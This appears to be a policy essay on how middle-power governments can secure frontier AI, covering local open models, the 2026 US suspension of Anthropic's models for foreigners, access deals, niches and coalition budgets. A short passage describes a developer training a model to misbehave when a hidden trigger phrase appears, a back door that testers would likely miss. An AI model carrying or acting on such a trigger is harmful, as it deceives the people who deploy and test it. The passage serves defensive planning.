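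A government that wants a predictable bill can run an open model on its own chips. DeepSeek (2026) invites anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 chips to get in touch. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost $35 million a year, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's current bill. A deployment of that size might serve a few ministries, though not 5 million heavy users.

### Building on another country's model

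Running a model locally also protects a country from its supplier's decisions. On 10 September DeepSeek announced that it would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. Customers got a cheaper model that was better on most tests, but they had only four days to check that their software still worked. Anyone running a downloaded copy of V4-Pro could keep using it.

A downloaded model has its own risks. Lu and colleagues point out that most "open-source" models are really open-weight, so users can't see all the data and methods behind them. A model might give slanted answers about Taiwan or human rights, which testers can find by asking. Its developer could also have built in a back door by training it to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would probably miss it. A government can reduce the danger by limiting what the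 model may do without human approval and keeping it out of defence and intelligence work.

A country that avoids Chinese models has to accept weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open American model from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6. The frontier has recently taken about nine months to improve by that much. Countries using Chinese models will probably still depend on the United States for the Nvidia chips that run them.

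The think tank Chatham House classes small distilled models as part of aligning with a superpower, since it imagines middle powers getting them through partnerships with companies such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. It classes open models as a way for countries to hedge by combining suppliers. Japan, for instance, uses American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for its government. The think tank warns that hedging takes a lot of expertise and may make both superpowers suspicious.

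A country that hedges needs people who can test each new model, adapt it and move public services from one model to another. Lu and colleagues recommend having multiple sources of software, chips, technical experts and energy. The software is free to download, but a small country may struggle to hire enough experts.

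## Alliances among like-minded states

A country that can't hire enough AI experts or buy enough chips could share them with others in the same position. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for this in his speech at the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026, transcribed in *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026). He argues that a middle power negotiating alone with a superpower has to accept what it is offered, and that middle powers then compete to be the most accommodating. Sharing the cost, he says, is cheaper than each country trying to become self-sufficient. On AI, he said Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" to avoid being forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the superpowers and the giant cloud companies.

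Carney didn't say what these democracies would build or buy. A middle power can develop its own models, buy access to foreign ones, specialise in something AI developers need, side with a superpower, or pool resources with other middle powers. Most will do some of each. In spring 2026, an American company and then the American government gave them reasons to think harder about how to combine these options.

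### The scramble for Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it because it feared large-scale cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026). About 50 had access at first. Foreign banks and governments now had to ask an American company for help if they wanted to find the holes in their own software before an attacker did.

Some countries got access to Claude Mythos sooner than others. Anthropic told Bloomberg in mid-April that British financial institutions would have the model within days (*Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). The Bank of England had received a briefing, but no EU institution seemed to have access, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*. At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to extend access to about 120 organisations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *The Mythos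 Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic went further than that plan and added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). CPO Magazine reported that these included the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had waited eight weeks.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which it considered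 minor. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Foreign customers lost two models for 18 days. They could still use Anthropic's older models and everything OpenAI sold, so most of them went back to the capabilities of a few months earlier. The political shock was much greater, because the order treated allies and adversaries alike. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) quotes France's president, Emmanuel Macron, calling the order "strictly nationalist". Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. At a summit that week, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed giving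 a few "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, but disclosed few details (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

### Building alone

Some politicians concluded that their countries needed their own frontier models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, compared AI with nuclear power and said France must "master it or suffer it". *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports similar calls for AI sovereignty from the French centrist Gabriel Attal and from Geert Wilders on the Dutch far right.

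South Korea has already tried a version of this, with its government supporting several Korean consortia that compete to build national models. According to its science ministry, South Korea produced eight of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable ones in 2025, while the United States produced 59 and China 35. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls this striking for a country with so much less money, but says the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. France's Mistral still develops models, but it has also started renting out computing capacity and hosting other companies' models. It relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as an investor and customer.

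Leicht thinks a national champion can be worse than no plan, because it "fails extraordinarily slowly". A government that has put a few hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year before admitting it wasted the money. Meanwhile, it may make its own offices use the local product. Leicht's example is French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting trying to log in to a homegrown substitute for Zoom, then give up and use the phone. The example is a joke about France, but a hospital that had to use a worse model for patriotic reasons would have a serious problem.

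Building alone is therefore expensive for a country, and if it protects its national champion, it also gets a worse model. The best argument for building alone is that even a mediocre model is worth having in an emergency if nobody else can switch it off. Leicht accepts this and suggests that European allies might jointly keep a developer such as Mistral as a fallback. That would cost each of them much less than a national champion.

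### Buying access

Leicht recommends importing frontier AI under long-term agreements, which he calls "compute for access". A government would help an American developer to build data centres, for example by providing land and power, and in return the developer would guarantee service to its ministries and companies. OpenAI already has agreements of this kind with several countries, but Leicht considers most of them too small to supply a whole economy. He thinks a technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest, though it has stalled. (Leicht has also co-written a plan for promoting American AI exports to allies, so he has put this case to both sides.)

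There is also an economic argument that access is enough. A model can't make a car or treat a patient without factories, skilled staff, suppliers and customers' trust, and most of those are outside the United States. If several developers sell similar models, they will undercut one another, and most of the value will go to users. The imaginary state with a GDP of $1 trillion would pay $9.4 billion a year to give 5 million workers heavy use of Claude Opus 5. If that raised GDP by 5 percent, or $50 billion, the state would keep about $40 billion after paying the developer.

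The 5 percent figure is invented, but any gain above about 1 percent would cover the cost. The argument is weaker if one developer gets far ahead of the others, because it could then charge much more. It could also stop selling its best model to, say, drug companies and develop drugs itself.

A supplier can withdraw access, as the June order showed. On the same figures, losing the whole benefit of AI for 18 days would cost the imaginary state about $2.5 billion, compared with the $46 billion a year it would need to match the frontier. Losing it for a full year would cost only a little more than a year of matching, and the state could recover much of that loss by switching to an open model. These figures are averages, though, and a bank that lost its best defensive model during an attack could lose far more than 18 days of productivity gains.

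Leicht distinguishes a cut-off from two milder risks. The supplier could raise its prices, or it could divert scarce computing power to its own training runs and domestic customers. A country can protect itself against high prices by writing its software to work with several models. Shortages are harder to handle because nobody can stockpile AI capability, but buying from data centres in several countries helps. To prepare for a complete cut-off, he recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a friendly second-tier developer in reserve.

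He calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporter's reputation for years. The June order did hurt Anthropic, which lost its American customers for those models too. But officials apparently issued it because of a jailbreak, not to coerce anyone, so concern for reputation may not prevent the next order. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped a foreign government, because the company has to obey American law. A data centre on the government's own soil would not have helped either, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. A second supplier did help, but only because the order covered just one company's models. If Washington applied such an order to all American developers, foreign governments would be left with the models whose weights they already held.

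### Becoming hard to replace

A country that sells something AI developers can't do without should be able to bargain for access to frontier models. Chatham House recommends choosing one or two such niches, concentrating investment on them, and using them to negotiate guaranteed long-term access. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and Taiwan has the chip-maker TSMC. Countries with cheap power or cool weather, such as Canada, Sweden and the Gulf states, could offer sites for data centres. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, because by 2030 it could be in short supply even in the United States.

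The country can't spend the money on other things, and it may pick the wrong niche. In 2014 few people would have guessed which companies would matter now. Britain had one of them, DeepMind, and let Google buy it that year for a little over $500 million. Chatham House considers this a major strategic mistake and wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

A niche can also lose its value once a country uses it to threaten others. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu (2026) cites this case in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* to argue for small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Liu's example is the supply chain for chips that use light, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies provide different parts. Because each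 participant needs all the others, none can easily bully the rest.

The Netherlands' position is weaker than ASML's monopoly suggests. American export rules cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington has leverage over the Dutch as well. Europe also lacks a coordinated chip policy, which reduces its bargaining power, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. If the Netherlands stopped supplying chip-printing machines, American data centres would keep running for years on the chips they had, whereas Dutch users would notice the loss of American models immediately. Brookings advises middle powers to treat these positions as a reason for both sides to behave well, rather than use them as threats.

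### Siding with one superpower

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to rely openly on the United States. It offered money, energy and land for a giant data centre, and got access to American chips and models. Chatham House thinks this kind of alignment can be the most rational choice for a country with a serious security threat or few experts of its own, because it is quick and avoids the cost of developing anything. In return, the country gives up its freedom to deal with the other side. It also has to trust its patron to keep supplying it, and the June order made no exception for Emiratis.

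Leicht (2025) explains in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that the appeal of a patron depends on what the superpowers think AI is for. If both treat AI as a weapon and restrict access to it, a middle power needs a patron, and must be both useful and good at keeping secrets. If both treat AI more like oil, it only needs money. The hardest case is one in which the United States restricts its best models while China gives slightly weaker ones away. A middle power must then choose between expensive access to the frontier and cheap access to models behind it, and it may find out too late which one it needed. The situation in 2026 looked much like this last case, since Mythos was restricted and Kimi K3 was free to download.

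The main American offer to allies is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to models. About two dozen governments have signed its declaration. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while Fable 5 was still switched off. France had at first opposed joining.

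Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found "few tangible outcomes to date" after its June summit. The most notable were a training programme with Stanford University and a system for tracking valuable cargo, which will start in Panama. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) put the American aid announced at the summit at $50 million. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that in November ten governments, including Japan, India, Britain and the UAE, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. They also proposed five working groups. The State Department intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about what Anthropic spends on compute and staff every two days, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply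 Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money had been approved or spent.

Membership may also limit what else a country can join. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 members. Kazakhstan had signed the American statement and joined the Chinese organization. But the draft didn't name China, and Brookings points out that Washington could apply the same wording to a joint project between Europe and Japan. Reuters couldn't find out whether officials would send the letter.

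### Pooling resources

Proposals for middle powers to work together range from a few shared offices to an industry costing hundreds of billions of dollars. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is at the modest end. It accepts that Britain and Canada won't build the largest models and concentrates on putting good ones to use. The two countries would jointly fund military AI that is nearly ready for service, buy AI under common standards, and test systems using the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. They would also share military trial sites and make it easier for AI staff to move between the two countries. Other countries could join later.

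This plan would cost little, and each government would give up only some control over its standards and purchases. The two countries already work together on a small alignment research programme, but the wider partnership is still a proposal. It would help both countries use foreign models well, but it would not help them replace those models if the supplier stopped providing them.

The Brookings proposal is more ambitious. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs, computing power and some data, while each country would keep control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there and would win on price, so the coalition would sell to customers who care who controls the system, such as operators of hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Countries that contribute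 more would get more access, and a large majority could approve spending over one member's objection.

Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each, probably too low for such a new chip, would cost about $720 million a year, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute. That may be enough for a good specialised model. Noetra expects to have a model that handles many kinds of input around 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030, by which time the US and China will have advanced too.

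Europe has pooled its industrial strength before, with great success in the case of Airbus. Several European countries created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers, and it had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and airlines that had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a later attempt to build a European alternative to the American cloud companies, had a standards association, little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product. After years of meetings and pilot projects, it had produced no serious competitor.

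The EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, have more funding than Gaia-X did. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion more from private investors. The first should open around mid-2028. But that is not much money for seven sites, and Brookings complains that member states still compete over who will host the computers and whose company will benefit. The programme will give European developers a place to train models, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for producing a good one.

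### A coalition's budget against Anthropic's

The table covers a hypothetical pool of AI funding from the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It spreads the EU's gigafactory funding and Canada's £1.1 billion computing strategy over five years. Japan and South Korea divide their spending among many programmes, so the figure for each is an assumed $5 billion a year.

| Contribution | Per year |
|---|---|
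| EU and national money for gigafactories | $2.3bn |
| Private money for gigafactories, if it arrives | $4.7bn |
| Canada's computing strategy | $0.3bn |
| Japan and South Korea (assumed) | $10bn |
| **Total** | **$17.3bn** |
| **Anthropic's compute and staff** | **$46bn** |

The coalition would have 38 percent of what Anthropic, a single American developer, spends. If Anthropic's compute costs doubled next year, the share would fall to 20 percent. Without the assumed and hoped-for amounts, the public money from the EU and Canada would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's spending.

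Even this comparison makes the coalition look stronger than it is, because its members would never give all the money to one developer. Much of it would go to universities, start-ups and data centres in politically important regions. However, $17.3 billion would cover half of what Anthropic spends on everything except serving its customers.

The coalition's members have a combined GDP of more than $25 trillion, so $46 billion would be less than 0.2 percent of it, compared with 4.6 percent of GDP for the imaginary state acting alone. They could afford a frontier developer if they agreed to pay for one, but they would face the same wait for chips and power as a single state.

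Brookings estimates that its plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Spending $300 billion over five years would come to $60 billion a year, more than Anthropic spends, even though the coalition wouldn't try to match the frontier. The plan costs so much because it includes power supplies, chip-making and the work of fitting AI into factories and public services. Brookings admits that existing European and national funds can provide only tens of billions.

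It suggests that governments could supply much of the rest as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Promising 1 percent of that to the coalition's products would provide €20 billion, or about $23 billion, which is more than the whole budget in the table. Companies could borrow against such orders, as Airbus could. But hospitals and railways would need products that work, which makes Leicht's story about French video calls relevant. A binding order helps a company that is nearly good enough, but it can also keep a bad one in business for years. A sensible contract would let the buyer leave if the product fell too far behind the alternatives.

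### Who counts as like-minded

Carney spoke of like-minded democracies, but in the days before his speech Canada had agreed to new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar. He defends this as "variable geometry", which means having different partners for different problems. Pax Silica, which includes the UAE and Qatar, both monarchies, but leaves out Canada, uses a different test. Its members seem to want to depend less on China, or at least are willing to say in Washington that they do.

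Democracies that are suspicious of China could still disagree over the decisions a joint AI project would require. They compete for the same factories and customers, and Japan and South Korea have already used trade against each other. All the likely members also need American chips. According to Brookings, Washington might respond to an independent coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security alliances to discourage members. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips in advance. A member that hosts American troops, such as Japan or South Korea, would probably give in to US pressure sooner than one that doesn't.

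China would divide coalition members further. The strongest models they could download and keep are Chinese. Banning these models would remove the coalition's best protection against an American cut-off, but if it builds on them, the members closest to Washington may have to leave. Members might compromise by using Chinese models in offices and hospitals but not in defence, though they would have to agree on how to treat less clear cases, such as power grids.

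Some kinds of cooperation need much less agreement than others. Every country that uses Kimi K3 has to check it for slanted answers and back doors, and these countries could divide the tests and share the results even if they disagreed about everything else. Joint purchasing needs more trust, because a member that gets a better private offer will be tempted to take it. A shared frontier model needs the most, because its owners would have to agree on who may use it for weapons and what happens to a member that quarrels with the others. Otherwise a country might just replace its dependence on Washington with dependence on Paris or Tokyo. The owners could prevent this by giving every member a full copy of the weights, which no one could then take back, but the model would be only as secure as the most careless member's computers.
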